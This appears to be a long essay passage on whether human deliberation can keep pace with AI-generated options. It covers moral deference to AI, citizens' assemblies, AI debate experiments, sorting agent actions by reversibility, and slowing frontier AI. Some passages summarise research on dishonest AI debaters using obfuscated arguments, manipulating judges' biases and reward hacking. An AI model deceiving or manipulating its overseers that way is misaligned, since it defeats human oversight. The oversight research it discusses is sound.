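Even if an AI government passed every test and nobody could capture it, many people would still object to it, for the same reason they would object to a kind and competent dictator. They believe that people have a claim to govern themselves, even if they do it less well.

Bentham's Bulldog finds it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only because it leads to good decisions. Societies don't let children vote, and few people think the public must have a say in which cancer treatments researchers develop. These examples don't settle the matter, since children eventually get the vote and public officials answer to voters for what they fund. People might accept expert decisions on some subjects because they keep the power to choose those subjects.

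A second argument is that digital minds could greatly outnumber people, and a human government might neglect them. Bentham's Bulldog estimates that a handoff would benefit at least billions of beings for every person it disenfranchised. This would be a powerful reason for a handoff if true, but it requires AI systems to be conscious, to multiply enormously, and to be treated better by an AI government than by a human one.

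Bentham's Bulldog also suggests a compromise in which people would keep control of the solar system while AI decided what to do with the rest of the universe. Most people probably care little about distant galaxies, so they would lose little. But they would still have to judge every option that affected life on Earth, from scooters to medical experiments on pigs, so better AI decisions about distant galaxies would not shrink the backlog.

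One commenter distinguished political power from control over one's own life. The commenter argued that most people already have almost no influence on their governments and might live more freely under a benevolent emperor. That is possible, but they would keep that freedom only while the emperor remained benevolent.

### Is it enough to be told the right answer?

Philosophers disagree about moral deference, which means accepting a moral view because someone else holds it. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, describes a person wondering whether it is wrong to eat meat. She can rely on a friend's word about whether animals suffer, and discuss the moral question with the friend. But many philosophers find it odd for her to accept, purely on trust, that eating meat is wrong. Their reaction is puzzling because she may gain moral knowledge if the friend is right.

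Sarah McGrath's *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009) argues that the oddness of deferring to others about morality is a problem for people who believe in objective moral facts. They readily defer to others about science and geography. If some moral facts are equally hard to discover, some people should be better at discovering them, and deferring to those people should seem just as normal. Handing moral judgment to AI systems that find moral truths would be an extreme case of such deference.

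Hills replies that moral understanding is more than moral knowledge. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can do several things:

- follow another person's explanation of why it is wrong
- explain it in her own words
- work out from the reasons that the act is wrong
- apply similar reasoning to new cases

She develops these abilities through practice, much as people learn to ride a bicycle, so another person's word usually cannot give them to her.

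The woman who was unsure about painful experiments on pigs shows why this matters for new options. Suppose an AI system tells her, correctly, that the experiments are wrong because of the pain, but she remembers only the verdict. A year later, a company breeds pigs that cannot feel pain. If she understood the reason, she could see that it no longer applied. Since she doesn't, she has to ask again, and will have to for the next option too. A society that understands its earlier decisions can reuse the reasons when new options arrive.

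Hills also thinks that understanding affects the moral worth of an action. Kant contrasted a shopkeeper who gives the right change out of duty with one who does so out of self-interest. Hills adds the case of a person who gives the right change only because someone said it was right. This person does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. Hills accepts that people with poor judgment may do better by deferring to someone wiser. Supporters of a handoff could answer that everyone has poor judgment compared with a superintelligent AI.

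*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that moral deference is no more problematic than deference on other matters. People often ask for moral advice, and with good reason. In one of Sliwa's examples, a couple wonders whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more for their wedding. The couple would benefit from a yes, so a friend may judge the question more fairly. If they kept thinking after hearing the friend's advice, they might only talk themselves out of following it.

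Sliwa thinks that when relying on moral advice seems odd, something else is wrong. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child is disturbing because he doesn't already know the answer. A woman who accepts one friend's view on eating meat goes wrong because thoughtful people disagree about it, and another friend might have told her the opposite. Someone who owned a painting of disputed authenticity would make the same mistake if she believed whichever expert she happened to ask.

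This argument supports AI advice when people have a personal interest in the answer, as when a council sets its members' pay. It is weaker where thoughtful people disagree, which is where the public most needs to deliberate. There, an AI system would be one more expert in the dispute until people had independent reasons to think it more reliable than the others.

Sliwa is also troubled by the example of a woman with no self-confidence who leaves all her moral decisions to her husband, because she seems to have stopped making her own. Handing judgment to AI looks more like this than like asking a friend about a wedding, so even a strong defence of moral deference offers it limited support.

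According to *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, people may be wary of moral deference simply because the person they would defer to usually has no better judgment than they do. If this is correct, the wariness should fade once an AI system clearly had better judgment, but people would still need a way to tell that it did.

### AI that gives reasons

An AI adviser could help people reach their own judgments. In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai distinguish "authority machines", which tell a user to order the vegan pizza instead of the steak, from "inspiration machines", which ask why she might choose the pizza. If an authority machine stops working, its users are no better at moral decisions than before, and they may be worse because they have had less practice.

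An inspiration machine doesn't need to be a moral expert. Landes and colleagues give the example of a scientist whose colleague always jokes that her statistics are wrong. One day the joke makes her recheck her analysis, and she finds a real mistake. A user who checks an AI system's reasons for herself can likewise learn from it without proving that it has good moral judgment. The system still influences her by choosing which reasons to mention, and she has to be willing to think about difficult questions when a simple answer is available. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, also distinguish people who are convinced by an AI's reasons from those who merely defer to it, and warn that deferring can reduce understanding.

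*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) proposes that people treat an AI system's output as one reason to weigh with the rest of their evidence, not as a replacement for their judgment. This is a sensible rule for someone who has other evidence and time to consider it, but a hurried councillor would often lack these.

### Judging as citizens

If people leave moral questions to AI, the effects reach beyond their own decisions. *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* (Fileva, 2022) rejects the main accounts of what is wrong with moral deference, including the one based on understanding. On Fileva's alternative, as Landes and colleagues explain it, members of a community share the work of governing it morally, so they have a duty to use their own moral reasoning, and those who always defer are free-riding on everyone else's effort. If nobody questions a moral authority, whether a priest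 or a philosopher, nobody will notice when that authority is wrong, and the same would apply to an AI system.

People also need someone to answer for decisions made on their behalf. Schmitz and Bryson argue that citizens can accept officials' power because those officials answer to elected politicians and respond to penalties, as an AI system would not. Schmitz and Bryson don't oppose the use of AI in government. They think that gaps in responsibility result from how governments design their systems, and they propose three rules:

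1. Keep clear and fair lines of human accountability.
2. Make sure that the people who work with AI can check that it is functioning correctly.
3. Use AI only where it does not weaken the government's legitimacy or its ability to provide long-term stability.

Handing the judging to AI would deliberately break the rule about human accountability. Supporters could argue that accountability exists only to control fallible people and that a virtuous system would not need it, but people would first have to know that the system was virtuous. They might also reject the arrangement, since the research reviewed in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) suggests that people are reluctant to let AI make moral decisions. When something goes wrong, they want to ask questions, hear an explanation and hold someone responsible.

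### What people gain from deliberating

DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, argues that deliberation is worth more than the recommendations it produces. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) describes seven abilities that people strengthen by deliberating and lose without practice. The table gives some of its examples of how AI could replace or strengthen each ability.

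| Ability | AI use that would replace it | AI use that would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | Telling members what they probably think | Asking members about their values and the tensions between them |
| Reasoning | Weighing the arguments for members | Turning a long briefing into audio or video |
| Dialogue | Writing a member's contribution | Translating between members who speak different languages |
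| Vulnerability (sharing feelings and tolerating conflict) | Simulating witnesses in place of people with real experience | Pointing out an objection that the group has ignored |
| Collaboration | Presenting a finished summary as the group's view | Drafting a summary for the group to revise |
| Imagination | Describing the future for members to discuss | Finding precedents and modelling possible side effects |
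| Facilitation | Deciding who speaks and when | Giving private hints to an inexperienced facilitator |

A tool should be judged by what people can do once they no longer have it. People who have trained with an abacus can still do arithmetic without one, but a tool that does a task for its users may leave them less able to do it themselves. Chwalisz and colleagues therefore advise organisers to ask what participants would lose from each use of AI.

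Members lose almost nothing when AI handles transcription, translation and scheduling. In the Luxembourg town of Esch-sur-Alzette, for example, 40 assembly members deliberated in seven languages with the help of AI summaries that facilitators had reviewed. When AI drafts a summary or filters the questions for experts, it takes over some of the members' work, which may be acceptable if they can examine and change the result. But if AI makes sense of the discussion for them, or replaces the encounter between people, the exercise is no longer deliberation. One facilitator described sorting ideas into themes as "the heart of the process".

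Chwalisz and colleagues hesitate to call the Habermas Machine deliberation, because its participants never interact directly. They object more strongly to AI delegates, because the people the delegates represent practise none of the seven abilities. In the Irish citizens' assembly on abortion, testimony from people the law had affected was among the most consequential parts, and Chwalisz and colleagues doubt that an AI simulation could have had the same effect.

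They also advise governments to train more facilitators and invest in publicly controlled AI models. If assemblies depended on a few AI companies, a price rise or a political dispute could halt them, but people who knew how to deliberate without AI could carry on.

There is still little evidence for these benefits. Chwalisz and colleagues hypothesize that decisions are more rigorous and legitimate when the process strengthens people's abilities, and they call for long-term studies to measure those abilities. The trials in which people did worse after losing an AI assistant offer some support, but they tested individuals, not groups settling a public dispute.

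The argument also doesn't require people to judge everything. Citizens might keep their abilities by deliberating on ten options a year while AI decided the other 990, just as someone who drives to work can stay fit by running twice a week. However, the ten decisions would have to matter. Some members of Snohomish County's assembly wondered why they were there, and they would have had even more reason to do so if an AI system could have overruled any of their decisions.

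### What would count as keeping pace?

Suppose a city faces 1,000 options a year and lets AI decide on all of them, and its decisions are better on average than the council's would have been. If only the quality of decisions matters, as Bentham's Bulldog suspects, the city is keeping pace. Humans do none of the work, so Amdahl's law no longer limits the speed-up.

Sliwa's argument would support this arrangement when people had good reason to think the AI was reliable and the question was not controversial. By Hills's standard, the city would have the right answers without understanding them, though residents could gain some understanding by studying the reasons afterwards. Schmitz and Bryson's rules would require officials who could check the systems and answer for the results. Chwalisz and colleagues would consider the arrangement a failure even if every decision were right, because residents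 would end the year less able to govern themselves.

If the council insists on judging everything itself, it settles 50 options well, and the other 950 spread without any decision. This fails if only quality matters, and it is hardly self-government either, because nobody has judged most of the changes in residents' lives. Anyone who rejects AI judgment for the sake of self-government therefore still needs a way to deal with the backlog.

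Many people care about both the quality of decisions and who makes them, so whether to let AI decide depends largely on how much better its decisions would be and whether a mistake can be reversed. When a city can reverse a decision, as with scooters, residents lose little by deciding for themselves, even if AI would have done slightly better. When a decision is permanent, such as how to divide up space, a mistake does far more harm, so better judgment matters far more. But if people trusted the wrong AI system with such a decision, that mistake would be permanent too. The decisions with the strongest reason to let AI decide are therefore also the ones where people would need the most evidence that its judgment was better.

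## Can deliberation speed up while people keep the judgment?

Until people have that evidence, they will have to judge the hardest options themselves, and faster than they do now. Some proposals would give them better tools or change how AI advises them. Others would relieve them of easy decisions or slow the arrival of new options.

### Building the tools early

Companies will probably build tools for judging options eventually, but perhaps late, because citizens' assemblies have less money to spend than customers such as drug companies. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue for speeding up the development of forecasting systems, fact-checkers, negotiation aids and similar tools. They think a well-aimed effort could bring some of these tools forward by many months or even years. When AI is improving quickly, a few months can determine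 whether a society has the tools to judge a dangerous technology before that technology arrives.

Developers could collect past decision-making mistakes as training data, write tests that measure a tool's performance, or design the interface before the models behind it are good enough. Supporters could prepare institutions to use the tools and persuade AI companies to devote computing power to them. A small group can do much of this without anyone's permission.

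Forecasting provides some evidence that good tests help. In Metaculus's tournaments, the best bots caught up with professionals in little more than a year, though general improvement in AI models probably explains most of that gain. But forecasts are unusually easy to score, because events show which ones were right. No event will show whether Parisians weighed riders' freedom correctly against pedestrians' comfort, so tests will help least with this kind of weighing, the stage where people are slowest.

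Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) gives examples of what to build. Rhetoric highlighting would flag sentences that are persuasive but misleading. Provenance tracing would show where a claim came from and how well the evidence supports it. Someone who has heard 22 claims from a persuasive AI system would need over an hour to check them at three minutes each. If tracing cut each check to 20 seconds, she would need about seven minutes and might be willing to check them all.

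These are ideas for products, and nobody has yet shown that they improve decisions. One commenter on *Strategic awareness tools design sketches*, a post about part of the series, expects the vast majority of users to be passive, and even keen users to investigate only subjects where they think they have special insight. If so, most people would accept a highlight as readily as they accept a summary, and whoever built the highlighter would determine which sentences looked misleading.

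A more basic objection is that the same tools also make options arrive faster. A forecast that helps a regulator judge a drug also helps a company choose which drug to develop. In Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt consider a related worry, that speeding up any AI application might bring very powerful AI sooner. They reply that some tools, such as negotiation aids, have little to do with core AI progress. They accept that the effect could be significant for others, such as automated research, and say people should weigh it as a downside.

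Suppose 100 major options arrive each year and a society settles 50, so its backlog grows by 50 a year. A tool that doubled the number settled would stop the growth. If the tool also raised arrivals to 160, the backlog would grow by 60 a year, faster than before. A tool therefore slows the backlog's growth only if it increases the number of options settled by more than the number arriving, which favours tools that mediate public disputes over general research assistants.

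The effort might also be wasted. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that market forces could soon overtake a subsidised tool, or that a new generation of AI could make it obsolete, as deep learning did to older translation software. They recommend focusing on tools the market neglects and on periods when even a short lead would matter.

People may not use the tools well either. In the comments on *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*, which proposes greatly improving society's reasoning and coordination, one reader argued that someone in 1980 would have expected the internet to do more for sensible decision-making than today's chatbots, yet its effects were mixed. The post's author agreed that current models would by default make things both better and worse, and that the plan would fail if AI advanced very fast. But the uses that need the most advanced systems, such as international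 negotiation, need only a few users. That is a fair point about treaties, but a citizens' assembly also has to persuade people outside the room.

### Separate evaluators

A council would have more reason to trust AI advice if the adviser had no connection to the system that designed the option. Separate ownership would reduce conflicts of interest, but it might do less to prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared Jev, an evaluator that works differently from a language model, with language models from several companies. In 82 of 83 cases where Jev was confident and wrong, the middle verdict of a panel of three language models was the same wrong answer.

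The answer key may have been wrong about some of those answers. If it was right, a council that treated the panel's agreement as confirmation would have been misled almost every time Jev was confidently mistaken. The council could measure this risk beforehand by planting known flaws in old proposals and counting how many both evaluators missed. It would learn less about types of flaws that nobody had yet discovered.

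### AI systems that argue with each other

A council could also judge a debate between two AI systems that argue opposite sides. *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed this as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The hope is that keeping up a lie is harder than exposing one, so the honest side would usually win even if the judge isn't an expert.

Debate could also save the judge a great deal of reading. Suppose one AI system summarises 200,000 words of evidence and its opponent says the summary is false. The opponent picks the half of the evidence that the summary misrepresents, then the half of that half, and so on. After 18 steps, the dispute has narrowed to a single word, though in practice the judge could stop much earlier, at a paragraph she can read herself. Doubling the evidence would add just one step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves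 a general result of this kind, that the number of points a judge must check grows only with the logarithm of the size of the problem.

The mathematical theory of debate assumes that a human judge can answer yes or no to any question a debater asks, as in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026). Someone undecided about whether a pig's pain outweighs a human life cannot give such an answer. *AI safety via debate* acknowledges that narrowing a dispute to one point works when considerations combine simply, like items in a budget, but may fail when people must weigh different kinds of evidence together. A dishonest debater could also make an argument so tangled that its opponent cannot find the flaw in the time available. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument and have proposed ways to limit the problem.

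Experiments with people are modestly encouraging. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether factual claims about the disease were true, before and after talking to AI. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and in others a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side. Each session took about 11 minutes.

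*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison, which was part of a study with 507 people. The questions were about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

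| Study | Help | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | One AI adviser | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Two AI debaters | 63.2 | 70.1 |
| Carro and colleagues | One AI adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Carro and colleagues | Two AI debaters | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Carro and colleagues | Two AI debaters, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 |

A single adviser did the most harm when it was wrong. When Rahman and colleagues' adviser argued for a false answer to people who had started with the right one, only 49% kept the right answer. People who heard a single adviser also judged their own accuracy badly. Their Brier score was 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always rating their chance of being right at 50%, while people who heard a debate scored 0.231.

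These experiments made the lone adviser wrong about half the time, but a good real adviser would be right more often. In Rahman and colleagues' data, people were right about 84% of the time after hearing an adviser who argued for the truth, and 37% after hearing one who argued for a falsehood. If the adviser is right in a share a of cases, people's average accuracy in percent is 84a + 37(1 − a), which exceeds the 70% they reached with debate when a is above about 0.7. A council with a very reliable adviser might therefore get more right answers by listening to that adviser alone. Debate helps protect the council when nobody knows how reliable the adviser is, as is usual with a new kind of option.

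Debates are short enough to use widely. At 11 minutes each, debates on 1,000 options would take 183 hours, so a council with 1,000 hours a year could hold five on every option. But most public options raise more than five disputed facts, and each debate helps only a little. After a debate, people in Carro and colleagues' study were right only 57.6% of the time on questions with two possible answers.

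In Carro and colleagues' experiments, groups that voted after a debate did best, while three to ten minutes of discussion after the debate left accuracy unchanged, at about 62%. An assembly could therefore settle its factual questions by reading a debate and voting, and keep its discussion time for values. It could also use members' confidence to identify questions that need a second look. People who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone, but they made only about a quarter of the judgments.

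Researchers disagree about whether AI judges could replace human judges. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, more often than people. Carro and colleagues found no reliable gain. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance. Stronger models have since replaced both. When several copies of the same model judged together, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it, so such a panel might settle confidently on a mistake.

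Debaters could exploit human judges' biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that people judged more accurately when they relied on physical evidence, but that no style of reasoning protected them from their biases. Training AI systems to win debates could make this worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that debate training made models less likely to earn high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The paper still predicts that debaters will learn to manipulate the judge unless developers restrict them, for example by limiting the length of their arguments.

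All these experiments used questions with a correct answer. Two AI systems could also argue for and against the pig experiments, which would at least show people the best case on each side. Researchers couldn't score the judges against a correct answer, so they would need another way to measure whether the debate had helped.

### Assistants that ask instead of recommend

People can't simply adopt an AI system's answer if the system doesn't give one. Forethought's series includes "reflection scaffolding", an assistant that would act as a Socratic coach, asking people questions to help them understand their own views better.

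Reicherts (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, compared two AI assistants for investment decisions. One recommended what to do, while the other asked for the user's own reasoning and built on it. The second fit people's thinking better and led to slightly better outcomes.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared five designs with 290 people, who had to decide whether a theme was present in a text. Some had no AI help, and others got a recommendation, with or without an explanation or tools for exploring other interpretations. The last group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but got no recommendation. People performed similarly across the designs but differed in bias, meaning how readily they said the theme was present. A council that compared advisers only by how often people were right would miss this difference.

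In *Engaging with AI* (2025), AI-generated questions seemed to simplify a decision, perhaps by directing people to the main considerations. The researchers warn that questions may also lower people's trust in the AI. Lower trust could be an advantage, since the people who followed a chatbot's wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment would have benefited from trusting it less.

Questions from an assistant do more to protect a councillor's judgment than to save her time. If the assistant asked ten questions about each of 1,000 options a year and she spent a minute on each answer, she would need about 167 hours. The questions also direct her attention. A series of questions about the cost of scooters would lead her to think about money, even if every question was neutral. But she could notice and object to this more easily than she could spot an omission in a finished summary.

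### Sorting options by whether people can undo them

Even with better advice, a council still has an hour per option. If it let AI decide the options that are cheap and easy to reverse, it could spend far more time on the others. If AI made a mistake on a reversible option, people could notice it and change course.

The difficulty is recognising what people can undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions of AI agents, such as editing a file or sending a message, into five levels from harmless to irreversible. An action counts as exactly reversible only if it meets three conditions:

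- someone has a full record of how things were before
- whoever acted can restore that state without another person's help
- nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change

By this standard, even the Paris scooters were not fully reversible, because removing them from the streets could not undo the injuries. Waghmare and Sufi define a lower level of reversibility for actions that leave a limited difference people can accept, and most reversible public options would belong there.

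Sufi reviewed 148 of their draft ratings, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed. Of these, 75 stayed the same, 67 changed to a rating that was harder to undo, and six changed to one that was easier. The two researchers say this doesn't measure accuracy, since no independent reviewer took part. But it suggests that first guesses about reversibility may be too optimistic, often because they overlook who else might see a change or whose help would be needed to reverse it.

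A reversible decision can also become irreversible over time. In one experiment, restoring a saved copy of a file wiped out edits that someone else had made in the meantime. Similarly, if the city withdrew a cheap new transport service, it would harm parents who had moved house because the service made their commute possible.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 0.8% of 998,481 actions by AI agents appeared to be irreversible, according to an AI classifier. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people routinely keep old versions, so the irreversible share is probably higher among public options.

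Suppose 1,000 options arrive in a year, 2% of them are hard to reverse, and the council has 1,000 hours. If it could identify those 20 without error, it could spend 50 hours on each and leave the other 980 to AI. A real sorting method would miss some hard-to-reverse options and send the council some that are easy to reverse.

| Sorter | Hard-to-reverse options missed | Reversible options sent to people | Total for people | Hours for each |
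|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| Misses 10%, wrongly flags 5% | 2 | 49 | 67 | 15 |
| Misses 5%, wrongly flags 20% | 1 | 196 | 215 | 4.7 |

With the middle sorter, the council would have just enough time to read 200,000 words on each option, with less than two hours left to discuss them. The more cautious sorter misses only one option but leaves the council too little time to read the evidence on any of them.

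The two options that the middle sorter misses each year would take effect without a person judging them. If AI decides wrongly 5% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake is about 10% in a year and 64% over ten years. The true risk is probably higher, because the sorter and the AI system that makes the decision are both likely to misjudge an option with hidden lasting effects. If AI got 30% of such cases wrong, the chance of at least one mistake would be 51% in the first year.

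Random checks would find few of these options. If the council spent 100 hours checking 100 of the 933 delegated options, it would have about a one-in-nine chance of seeing any particular one and almost no time left to discuss the 67 it kept. It could do more by making delegated options easier to withdraw. A city could let AI approve a new service for one year, after which the approval would lapse unless people renewed it, and residents could ask the council to take back any decision that affected them. Neither rule would help if an option caused immediate and permanent harm.

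The council could also limit what AI may decide, whatever the sorter finds. *AllotNet* (2026), a model for allocating humanitarian aid, may queue cases for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". The reasoning is that technology can change quickly where a mistake means a wasted trip, but must change slowly where a mistake means someone loses their aid. The researchers have tested the model only on a simulated population.

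Sorting by reversibility alone would send too many decisions to people in some fields. Kidney transplants are irreversible, for example, but doctors cannot hold an assembly to deliberate on each one. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) instead sorts allocation decisions by the strength of the evidence. An AI auditor provisionally keeps a recommendation, suggests the opposite when medical research contradicts it, or requests more review when there is too little evidence. This is reasonable where people have already agreed on the system's goals, as American doctors and patient groups largely did when they backed the reformed kidney formula, but there is mostly no such agreement on new options.

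Pressure to save time could gradually increase the share of decisions that AI makes. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, warns that organisations under pressure "ratchet delegation upward". It recommends a register of everything the team has delegated, time set aside for checking, and the freedom to give a task back to people without embarrassment. Anthropic found something similar among users of its coding agent. New users let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions' experience did so in over 40%.

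The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%, so they may have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. A council could do the same with reversible options. But a programmer often notices a problem within minutes, while a city may not see the effects of a new lending policy or teaching method for years.

### Slowing the arrival of options

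If people still can't judge the hardest options fast enough, the remaining possibility is to slow the technology that produces them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think speeding up good tools is usually easier. Anyone can build a tool, but if one company holds back an invention, another may develop it.

Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, think rivals in AI development could slow down together. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), they propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to help set the pace at which companies develop the most advanced AI.

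They compare the race between AI companies, and between the US and China, to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who expects the others to leave will settle for a hare. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two rivals, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. Each rival then does better by slowing down if it thinks the other is more than 75% likely to do the same, so the rivals need reassurance about each other more than they need punishment for racing.

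Landemore and Tang say that reassurance requires verification and a witness all sides believe. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, which could provide some of the verification. But evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds could not reassure a rival government. An assembly that represented the world's population might be a more credible witness.

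The argument fails if either side would rather win than slow down together. If racing while the other side paused were worth 5, a side would do better by racing whatever the other did, and reassurance would not help. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins". It also reports five polls in which 55% to 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Leaders might therefore come to value a shared slowdown more, but the polls don't show how many people would accept one if they thought China might not comply. Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, draws hope from the Montreal Protocol, which made companies switch from chemicals that damage the ozone layer by setting an end date for everyone.

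The technology would also keep advancing while the assembly meant to slow it did its work. Snohomish County needed most of a year for one local assembly. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore accepts that a full global process would take several years and proposes three stages. Within months, AI systems would consult a large part of the world's population and draft a short statement of what people want AI to do and never do. People would then discuss the draft online with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one that could approve, change or replace the draft.

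The fastest stage would depend most on AI. Landemore notes that the models reflect a narrower range of values than the world's people hold, and that a few companies control them. Those are also the companies whose pace would be in question. Having several models argue with one another would leave a record for people to examine, but it would not change who owned the models. Landemore compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for ignoring.

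An assembly would have more effect if it met before an urgent decision arose. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set the limits within which officials may act quickly, and later review whether they stayed within them. For instance, members could decide which kinds of system nobody may release without a public decision. They would still have to foresee the kinds of option that might arrive, and the most surprising would be the hardest to cover.
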